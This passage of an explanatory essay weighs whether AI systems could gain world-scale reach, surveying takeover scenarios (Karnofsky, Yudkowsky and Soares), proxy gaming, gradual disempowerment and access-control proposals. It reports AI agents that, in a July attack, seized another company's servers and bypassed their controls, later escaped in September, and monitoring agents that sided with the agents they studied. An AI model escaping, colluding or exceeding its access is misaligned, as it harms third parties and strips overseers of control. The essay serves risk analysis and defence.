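A system that controlled only computers could still do great damage, because software runs payments and power stations. Most of that damage would depend on equipment that people had already connected to computers. To make something new, such as a weapon or a robot factory, the system would need materials, machinery and successful experiments.

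Luuk argues that even a superintelligent system is limited by how long experiments take. However good its ideas are, it has to wait to find out which ones work. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, gives the example of drug discovery, where toxicity tests take weeks or months and clinical trials take years.

He illustrates the point with a model of an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time. Let r be the share of available hypotheses that would lead to progress. With probability β, the agent's intelligence, it picks the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive test is then

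π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

The more intelligent agent's speed advantage is its chance divided by the other's. Suppose one agent has β = 0.9 and the other β = 0.1. If half the hypotheses are productive, the first is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works half the time. If 5 percent are productive, it is 6.2 times as fast. The advantage can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times, however small r becomes. If progress requires twelve successful month-long tests in a row, even a perfect agent needs a year.

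The limit comes from the model's assumption that intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests, so a cleverer agent can't design a quicker experiment or learn more from the same one. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of deployed systems. He accepts that it offers little reassurance about purely digital attacks, where an agent can run many tests in seconds. In his simulations, a perfect agent finished about 95 times sooner in the digital case than in the physical one.

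AI can also make its human helpers more capable. The AI Security Institute reports that the best models scored up to almost 90 percent higher than human experts on troubleshooting questions about biology and chemistry experiments. It also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at some hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. An AI system that needs people to do physical work might therefore manage with less skilled helpers than before. They would still have to obtain materials and run the experiments, and each purchase or failed experiment could make someone suspicious.

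### Outlasting the response

People can stop an AI system by switching off the computers that run it if they detect the danger, know which computers are responsible and can do without them. Sienicki and Sienicki explain how each condition can fail. Testing may miss the behaviour. Many copies may be involved at several companies, so that stopping one leaves the others running. An organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but no other way to provide an essential service. Independent backups and staff who can still do the work by hand make it easier to switch the system off.

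OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs at any time during the July attack, but for days it didn't know that it needed to. Once people know they need to stop an AI system, it would struggle to resist them for long, because it depends on electricity, cooling, communications and replacement parts, which all come from industries run by people. If it wrecked those industries, it would soon stop working too.

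That dependence protects people only from a system that must survive to do harm. A system that games its objective may have no plan to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that one action could start a chain of failures that continues after the AI has stopped. Disrupting a harvest or damaging equipment across a continent could hurt people for a year even if engineers switched the system off within the hour. Outlasting the response matters most for slower harms, such as taking a growing share of the world's energy supply.

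### The case that AI could complete the steps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI would not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky calculated, from estimates of what a human-level system might require, that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year.

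A population that large could overcome the obstacles that stop a single agent. Some copies could earn money while others did research, wrote software or recruited human allies. They could eventually set up computers somewhere people could not easily shut them down. Karnofsky responds to the objection that AI has no body by arguing that it could pay or persuade people to act for it, and could operate machines remotely.

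The July attack lends some support to one part of this argument, since hundreds of agents divided up work and gave up their own projects to help one another. The argument is weakest at the beginning, because the copies would first run on the developer's own computers. The developer would have to miss what they were doing or have become unable to manage without them. The argument also assumes that most of the copies share an aim that conflicts with people's interests, and even in July some agents did not join the attack.

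In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare humanity facing a superintelligence to a person playing a much stronger chess program, who can't predict which moves will beat them but can be confident of losing. On this view, listing the bottlenecks doesn't help much, because a superintelligence would find ways round them that nobody had anticipated.

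They do tell one story in detail, as an illustration and not a forecast. An AI system escapes, obtains money, works through people who don't understand what they are helping, and causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors more dependent on AI. The story answers the objection about human-run industry because the system doesn't destroy its suppliers at the start. People keep the power stations and factories going until robots can replace them.

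The story shows that the steps are compatible with one another. A real system's chance of completing them depends on how far ahead of people it is, and the chess comparison assumes a very large lead. Chess also has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, whereas building a new technology requires discovering facts by experiment.

### The case that capability isn't power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, a very capable AI system would have little power without access to equipment and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent growing capabilities from turning into power. They think their opponents doubt this can be done and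 so rely on giving AI the right goals.

They also deny that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation so heavily that a human partner adds almost nothing. For the few practical jobs that need this speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep control of the overall system. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

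The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to turn one into the other. OpenAI's agents quickly used their skill with software to take control of another company's servers, but they got no closer to running a factory. The evidence therefore supports this part of the normal-technology view much better for physical power than for power over computers, and the view will become less reassuring wherever people connect computers to physical systems.

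The claim about defenders depends on whether they can trust their AI tools. Karnofsky's scenario is dangerous partly because the AI systems that might help people belong to the same population as the attackers. METR's analysis agents tended to side with the agents they were studying, which is a mild warning of this problem.

For the next few years, dependence on human-run industry is the best reason to doubt that an AI system could complete all the steps against organised opposition. Chip factories, mines and repair crews can't be copied like software. How long this will hold depends on progress in robotics and on how readily people would keep working for a system that paid them. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative in the sense that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance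 of hitting the earth before more measurements settled the question. Tests of separate skills can't determine the risk from AI, because the outcome depends on the whole sequence of steps and on how people respond.

### Two accounts of the conditions

Luuk and the Sienickis both reject the idea that intelligence alone would give an AI system control of the world, but they list different conditions. Luuk is concerned with a fast catastrophe, in which each step takes at most a couple of weeks. He names conditions that would together be sufficient:

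1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or acquires that knowledge quickly.
3. It quickly turns the knowledge into control of something that can cause a catastrophe.
4. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
5. It quickly misuses that ability.

Luuk thinks that a system usually won't acquire knowledge quickly where it has to invent something physical, and that it won't gain control quickly where important actions need separate approvals. He doesn't examine whether the system would misuse its ability, leaving that to alignment research. His list of conditions also ends when the system strikes, so it doesn't cover what the system would need to survive the response.

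Sienicki and Sienicki consider a system's capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence (skill at anticipating and adapting to opponents), along with the weakness of the surrounding safeguards. These are properties to assess rather than requirements that must all be met, because a system with little autonomy can still help a malicious user and a brief action can have lasting effects. Including persistence and strategic competence accounts for human opposition, which Luuk's list leaves out.

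They also separate a catastrophe from its permanent consequences. The probability of a catastrophe with permanent consequences is P(C) × (1 − Q), where P(C) is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of influence over its future. For example, if P(C) were 2 percent and Q were 90 percent, the result would be 0.2 percent. They give no estimates for these values, and they count gradual loss of human influence without a catastrophe separately. World-scale reach requires only the ability to cause the catastrophe, so evidence that people would recover doesn't show that a system lacks that reach.

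Neither paper provides data about real systems. Luuk's is more useful for deciding what to protect because it identifies the point at which knowledge becomes control. The Sienickis' is better at showing how much more than a description of a disaster is needed to argue that extinction would follow.

### A dangerous system behind a narrow authorisation

The steps above assume that an AI system has to build up power. Luuk also describes a shorter route, "disaster waiting to happen", in which something that can cause a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorisation separates it from misuse. A system that got past that authorisation might not need money, its own computers, a factory or a way to survive beyond a few minutes. It would need only a small motive, since a task-bound objective could lead it to use the wrong controls once.

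Some systems allow a single action to have worldwide effects. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, and governments guard them closely. Software updates are a more ordinary one. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. No AI agent or attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Most services recovered within days, so the failure fell far short of a global catastrophe, but it showed how far one authorised action can spread before anyone stops it.

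Separate approvals can slow this route down. In Luuk's digital simulations, requiring authorisation for some of the most important steps reduced a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. But his simulated agents always waited for authorisation, whereas OpenAI's agents bypassed their controls.

Luuk accepts that restricting access would ultimately be futile if every complex system contained a flaw leading to its most important controls and a superintelligence would always find it. He replies that an attacker must also have the means to exploit the flaw and must act before defenders respond, and whether it can do so depends on the system. Requiring two people to turn physical keys, for example, stops many software flaws from leading to the controls, unless an update has given the software another way to do what the keys do.

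## Can many limited systems together have world-scale reach?

Reach can accumulate across many limited AI systems without any of them trying to gain it. A system that tried to gain world-scale reach alone would have to get past guards, banks and rival defenders. But suppose one AI system sets rents across a country, while others screen job applicants, rank the news and sort claims for benefits. Each has a modest role, raises a score its owner can measure, and passes the tests for its job. Together they influence where people live, whether they work and what they know. If all the scores leave out something people need, the damage could be enormous even though nobody gave any one system much power.

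### Approving one product at a time

Approval processes usually assess how a product performs on its own, but the harm it does can depend on what other organisations use. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with software, and each wrongly rejects 20 percent of suitable people. If they use unrelated programs that err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it treats an application the same way each time, one suitable applicant in five is rejected by all ten. An auditor who tested the software at a single employer would measure an error rate of 20 percent in both cases.

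Employers can also lose out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows with a mathematical model that firms sharing one algorithm can make worse hiring decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any firm that uses it alone.

Dividing work between regulators adds to the problem. A bank supervisor examines lending and a medical regulator examines devices, but no agency has to approve the combined effect of hiring, lending and housing software on a person rejected by all three. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a similar "risk fragmentation problem". Researchers and regulators assess social harms such as discrimination separately from catastrophic ones, so dangers that neither assessment covers can build up. She recommends that the bodies watching each sector share data about emerging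 patterns, with central oversight for the most advanced AI. She bases this on financial regulation, where authorities have had to study how firms affect one another, partly because of events such as the Flash Crash.

### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the best-known account of how proxies could take over a society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because trial and error is not enough. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a good result.

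Christiano thinks machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for improving anything people can measure over a short period. He expects that improving these measures will gradually stop serving their original purposes. Companies would eventually raise profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislators would pass laws that seem to solve problems while voters become less able to see what the problems are.

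People would notice some of this and respond with better measures and bans on the worst abuses. Christiano's argument depends on these corrections eventually failing. As society becomes more complex, corrections become too hard for human reasoning to work out, so people leave that to trial and error as well, which again selects for something easy to measure. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but for a while they really are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether things are going well. People may never reach a consensus that the situation has become dangerous.

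Sources disagree about how capable the systems have to be. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* takes the argument to be about special-purpose AI that becomes more powerful. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* rejects that reading. The difference matters because a narrow program that forecasts complaints can't hide a police force's failures. Either the force has systems that can plan and predict what the public will believe, or its officials use the forecasts to hide the failures. If officials do it, better government could prevent much of the harm without any advance in AI safety.

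The start of Christiano's account is easy to believe because organisations run by people already game their measures. His claim that correction stops working is much less certain. Some neglected needs, such as hunger, can be recognised without special expertise. His account is more convincing for things whose absence is hard to notice, such as an accurate picture of the world. Even there, he assumes that AI will help persuaders more than it helps people who want to understand, and the outcome may depend on which kind of system people pay for.

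### When every system does as it should

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system gamed its objective or sought power. On their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even a destructive ideology needs living followers, which has limited the harm it can do to them.

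AI that replaced people in these roles would remove that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't rely on their taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might have just as little reason to invest in schools or respect the vote. Even if the state shared the companies' profits with citizens, they would be relying on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and on changing public attitudes to AI.

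In the milder outcome, people stay wealthy but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many people can't afford basic necessities. The worse outcome clearly meets the definition of world-scale harm. The milder one meets it only if people lose enough by no longer deciding anything important, even though they remain comfortable.

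Kulveit and colleagues point out that this drift can happen while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Every system would then pass even a perfect test for proxy gaming. The proxies that fail in this scenario are those used by whole institutions, such as profit and economic growth. These have tracked human welfare partly because people did the work and bought the products.

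The argument holds only if AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all work, including soldiering and administration. Those who keep employing people must also lose out to competitors who use AI instead, and the rest of society must fail to stop this replacement. AI assisted only about 6 percent of US work hours in mid-2026, so people still have most of their economic leverage.

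Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that would worsen the danger but not feedback that would restrain it. He makes the same objection to Kasirzadeh. People who lose their jobs or their say in government may organise, and their opponents will organise too. Countries may also choose different policies. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He still thinks the expectation of very advanced AI alone could cause severe social conflict before it arrives.

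Jedlička's objection is a strong argument against a smooth decline, but a weaker one against the possibility of losing control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could predict unrest and stop it early. Opposition might then succeed only if it came soon enough. A strike, for instance, puts little pressure on an employer once all the strikers can be replaced.

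### Small failures followed by a shock

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as when a superintelligence turns the world into paperclips. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. These disruptions come from several AI systems and spread through particular groups of institutions, whereas a superintelligence would be a single source with access to nearly everything.

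She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals exploit household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

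Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a regional crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since world economic output passed its pre-pandemic level within about two years. The scenario is a thought experiment with no estimate of probability, and she calls for simulations to test it further.

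Much of the harm in her scenario, including the attack on the power grids, also comes from people who misuse AI. Systems that game their objectives would contribute mainly to the weakening before that attack, for example if feeds spread false stories because they hold people's attention.

The accounts make different demands on AI systems and on the people who rely on them.

| Account | What AI systems would have to do | What people would have to do | Result |
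|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Pursue measurable goals so well that human reasoning can't compete | Keep relying on the measures after losing the ability to correct them | Proxies determine the course of society |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replace people in nearly all work, even if each system follows its instructions | Give way to competition and fail to coordinate | People lose their influence and perhaps their livelihoods |
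| Kasirzadeh | Cause or enable many moderate harms in connected sectors | Fail to repair the damage before a major shock | Permanent collapse |

### Feeds that optimise engagement

Social media systems with a measurable objective already reach billions of people every day. More than three billion people use Meta's apps daily, and algorithms choose much of what they see. A company can't easily measure whether a post was worth somebody's time, but it can measure engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, which also helps it sell advertising.

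Engagement is a flawed proxy for what users want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared posts that Twitter's algorithm chose with the latest posts from accounts that users followed. The algorithm chose posts with more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, and said those posts made them feel worse about the other side.

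Experiments have had mixed results on whether such feeds change people's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps and saw a different mix of posts, but the researchers detected no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that such experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had influenced people before the researchers turned it off.

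*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People switched in both directions, and those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more and became more conservative on some questions. According to figures quoted on the technology blog werd.io, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

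Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had little effect. Neither this change nor the reverse affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side, according to a summary of the experiment in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). Nature Asia explains that the algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and that its users became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who follow new accounts because of the algorithm will keep seeing them after it is switched off, which could explain the null result at Meta. But Gauthier and colleagues studied one platform in one year, and another company's algorithm may favour different politics or none.

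Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports an experiment on 1,256 US users of X, run without the company's help. The researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds, and over about ten days this changed feelings towards the opposing party by roughly two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 people. The systems reduced polarisation and affected how long people spent on the platforms and how often they had positive experiences there. They had no significant effect on the other seven main outcomes, including mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence.

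The experiments suggest that ranking has real but small effects on the average user over a few weeks. At this scale, small effects can matter, for instance in a close election. But most of the experiments changed only the participants' feeds and left everyone else's the same, so the results leave out any effect the algorithm has on what people write. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published extracts from an internal Facebook report on such an effect in Poland. After Facebook changed its algorithm in 2018 to reward comments and shares, one political party there estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50 to 80 percent. Comparing the two groups in a later experiment would not have revealed this change, because both would have read those posts.

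Simulations can change the feed for every user at once. In *Counterfactual assessment*, doing this with a chronological feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although engagement rose in about a third of the months. Attention also spread more evenly among the accounts people already followed. The simulation counts retweets, so it can't show whether politicians would have written different posts or whether voters would have believed them.

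### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs. They buy software that finds these patients by giving everyone a risk score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

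The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

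The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked its predictions against actual spending would have found nothing wrong. Doctors could recommend other patients for the programme, but this corrected only a small part of the bias. The error arose because the developers chose the wrong target, not because the software gamed its objective by searching for a loophole. It spread as one health system after another bought the product.

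Once someone had found the problem, it was fairly easy to reduce. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a new target that combined predicted costs with measures of health. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Under the new target they had 7,758 more, a reduction of 84 percent.

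### What would have to be different for a catastrophe

The feeds and the health score both influenced huge numbers of people, but most of what they controlled was also available elsewhere. A feed decides the order of posts, and its users can still read a newspaper or talk to their neighbours. Patients whose scores were too low missed out on extra help, which may have done serious harm, but they could still see a doctor. A similar bias would have been far more dangerous in software that decided, for every hospital in a country, who received any treatment at all.

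People could also check the results against information the software didn't produce. Obermeyer and colleagues had test results and diagnoses to compare with the scores. If an AI system had written the diagnoses, and its owner had trained it to keep costs down, patients whose care was likely to be expensive might have looked healthier in the records than they were, and the comparison would have shown no bias. Researchers could study X's algorithm partly because the platform still offered a chronological feed. If every platform had ranked everything, they would have had to build an alternative feed before they could measure the difference.

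How easily an owner can change a system also matters. The health software's manufacturer could switch to a better target without giving up its business. A social media company has less reason to change its feed if engagement brings in most of its revenue, though the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests it may not always have to choose between changing the feed and keeping that revenue.

These harms would become a catastrophe only if many systems also failed people at about the same time, or if the damage built up faster than anyone could repair it. The health score caused harm steadily over several years, while hospitals kept working normally. Neither case tests Kulveit and colleagues' claim about people becoming unnecessary, because the companies still needed customers and the hospitals still needed nurses. But the cases show that a flawed proxy can spread through a sector of the economy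 before anyone outside that sector has examined the results.

### Are the risks serious but not existential?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could do great harm to society as a whole. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list rising inequality, large job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, among other dangers. If AI is a normal technology, they consider these far more important than the risk of a runaway system. They expect people and organisations to cause the harm by using AI for their own ends, making existing problems worse. They think such risks are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious".

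They say their concern roughly corresponds to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. But they note that her account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they are worried about "the current path of capitalism". In this respect, their concern is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues, since ordinary competition drives both.

Narayanan and Kapoor give little support for their claim that these risks probably won't be existential. Their main historical example is the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation and harsh working conditions and, in response, socialist movements. Workers in many countries eventually won shorter hours and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers were able to win these things because factories and armies needed them. The disagreement is largely about whether human work will stay valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect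 that it will, because people will move to tasks that AI can't yet do, including deciding exactly what AI systems should do and supervising them. If AI became better and cheaper at those tasks too, the Industrial Revolution would be a much less reassuring precedent.

They do allow for one catastrophe from ordinary commercial use, in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys people's data. Each buyer would accept an agent on one phone or laptop, where little seems to be at stake, and no government would have to make a momentous decision. In 2021 Google counted more than three billion active Android devices, and it can update some of the software on most of them directly. A company in that position could add an agent to devices people already own, or give an existing agent more permissions.

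This is a difficult case for the argument that systems have to earn consequential roles by succeeding in minor ones. An agent might do well for years in the minor role of managing one person's phone. If it came to manage billions of phones, it would have reached a consequential role without passing any further test. A rare fault that a single household would barely notice could also affect all the devices at once if an update or a particular date triggered it.

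Losing people's photographs would be sad but not a threat to civilisation. The danger would be greater if people also relied on their phones to pay for food, prove their identity and get medical care, and if banks and hospitals lost access to their own systems at the same time. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 disrupted airlines and hospitals although it affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers. Technicians could repair the affected computers because most of the data was intact and other computers still worked.

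Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience and decentralisation against this danger. Resilience would help regardless of what caused the failure. For example, people could recover their data from backups that the agent could not delete, and shops could keep a way to take payments without a phone. Decentralisation helps only if the separate systems are unlikely to fail together. If ten companies each supplied agents for a tenth of the world's devices, but all ten used the same underlying model, one fault could still affect almost everybody.

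Kulveit and colleagues would expect problems even if the ten companies used different models, because all of them would face the same pressure to cut costs and give their agents more control. A competition authority could break up a company without changing which practices are profitable. It could easily count the companies that sell phones, but to judge whether their agents might fail together, it would need to know which models the agents use, how developers trained those models and which measures the agents try to raise.

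## Can access be kept narrow as AI systems become more useful?

People decide much of what AI systems can reach, so the premise that these systems will have world-scale reach is partly a prediction about those decisions. If organisations kept every system's access narrow and secure, and watched for harms that many systems cause together, the premise could stay false however badly designers chose the objectives. But the organisations would have to keep turning down useful work, including work their competitors accept.

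### Limiting what one agent can reach

Stix and colleagues recommend starting with access because it is easier to assess than capability. They found no consensus on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, which skills make up each capability, or how much of each would be dangerous. By contrast, an organisation can find out today whether its agent can send email. They propose limiting a system's deployment context (its task and setting), affordances and permissions.

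Suppose a container port wants an agent to plan the unloading of ships and scores it on how few hours each ship spends at the quay. The score leaves out how long lorries wait for their containers and whether refrigerated medicines spoil.

The port would first assess the deployment context. Planning where to put boxes is low-stakes in a furniture warehouse, but a port is critical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and complexity or lack of time would help the failure spread. They would have the port check which other systems rely on the agent's plan, such as the railway's timetable. They would reject some uses, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

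For each affordance, managers would ask whether the agent needs it and what else the agent could do with it. The agent needs the cargo lists and a map of the yard. It doesn't need to edit the port's bookings, and if it could, it might improve its score by turning away ships that are slow to unload. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could use them to give itself more computing power or wider privileges.

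Permissions limit what the agent may do with its access. At the port, the agent could propose a plan, but a supervisor would send it to the crane drivers. Stix and colleagues also want organisations to prepare for the possibility that future systems will persuade staff to give them more access, and to review all the limits regularly.

The agent could still game its score by having the cranes put every container in the nearest free space, which would get ships away quickly but bury the medicines under other cargo. However, the supervisor would see the queue of lorries and could change the plan, and the harm would mostly stay at one port.

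### Auditing every increase in access

A port that starts with narrow limits may loosen them by granting one reasonable request after another. Sharkey and colleagues therefore propose auditing every decision that gives an AI system more ways to affect the world. Such decisions include releasing the system to more people, connecting it to new tools, letting it learn while in contact with the outside world, and changing its guardrails.

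The proposal covers training as well as release, because a system can have dangerous access before any customer uses it. Under it, OpenAI's decision to switch off several safeguards for its July tests would probably have required an audit. For public releases, Sharkey and colleagues want developers to expand access in stages, with an audit before each stage. Both company staff and outsiders would carry out the audits.

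Within a year, managers at the port might ask to let the agent message lorry drivers, read the railway's schedule and change plans at night. Each request could look harmless compared with the access the agent already had. A useful audit would consider what the agent could do with all three permissions together.

Sharkey and colleagues deliberately put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility, though they believe their proposals could work in practice. The cost could be high. A company with 1,000 agents that changed each agent's access once a month would need 12,000 audits a year, so most would have to be quick checks. The proposal also depends on somebody reporting each change, but an agent that takes new access for itself doesn't submit a request, and a supplier may add a feature without telling the customer.

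### Why organisations widen access

Narrow access can remove much of the reason for using an agent. Suppose the port's agent revises its plan 200 times a day as ships arrive late and cranes break down. If the supervisor needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours. The port could hire a second supervisor, but it would be cheaper to stop checking small revisions or let the tired supervisor approve them unread.

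Suppose a rival port lets its agent run the cranes directly and unloads ships two hours faster. Shipping lines start moving their business there. If the rival then goes a year without an accident, managers at the first port may conclude that direct control is safe, though one year is weak evidence about rare accidents.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressures like these to prevail eventually. They predict a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system is capable enough to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong, and either has the access it would need or could get it by itself. People might create this state because they misjudge a system, accept more risk for more benefit, or feel they have to keep up with competitors. Stix and colleagues consider it implausible that society will avoid this state, but they still recommend trying to.

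Stix and colleagues also argue that something would eventually go wrong. The cause could be misalignment or a malfunction, such as an unexpected software error. As an example of a malfunction, they describe early language models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of letters. They call every deployment in a state of vulnerability "a roll of the dice" because nobody can prove in advance that a system has no such faults.

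How much this should worry people depends on the odds of disaster, which Stix and colleagues do not estimate. Over 50 years, a 1 percent annual chance would add up to about 39 percent, and a 0.01 percent annual chance to about 0.5 percent. The odds would change if people narrowed access after seeing smaller failures.

### Is poor control bad for business?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the pressure to widen access has limits, because customers don't want AI that makes costly mistakes, and regulation has ended races to cut safety in other industries. Their argument is strongest when the company that takes a risk also pays for the damage.

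Suppose the port could save $10 million a year by giving its agent direct control of the cranes, but doing so would also create a 1 percent annual chance of an accident that cost the port $200 million and everyone else $2 billion. The port's expected loss would be only $2 million a year, so it could expect to profit by taking the risk. The expected loss to society, including the port, would be $22 million a year, more than twice the saving.

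Making companies liable for what their agents do, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, would change this calculation. If the port had to pay for all the damage, it would lose money by giving the agent control. But if the port were worth $600 million, it could not lose more than that, however large the accident. Its expected loss would be at most $6 million a year, and taking the risk would be profitable again. Liability therefore becomes less effective as a system's potential harm exceeds what its owner can pay, and no company could pay for harm on a world scale. Preventing such harm would require rules that apply before an accident, or compulsory insurance from an insurer that could refuse cover.

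Besides liability, Kapoor and Narayanan want more research on controlling capable agents, better tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as an important way to slow the most advanced development and end the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments make the right investments and policies.

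### What AI companies did in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, leading AI companies restricted some of their own work. OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached what it classes as a critical level of cyber ability. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. According to OpenAI, Astra could, largely by itself, find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them if it had suitable tools and access.

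On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that, after the escape of 20 September, the company stopped the affected training run and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

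OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before resuming. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also barred internet access for frontier model training.

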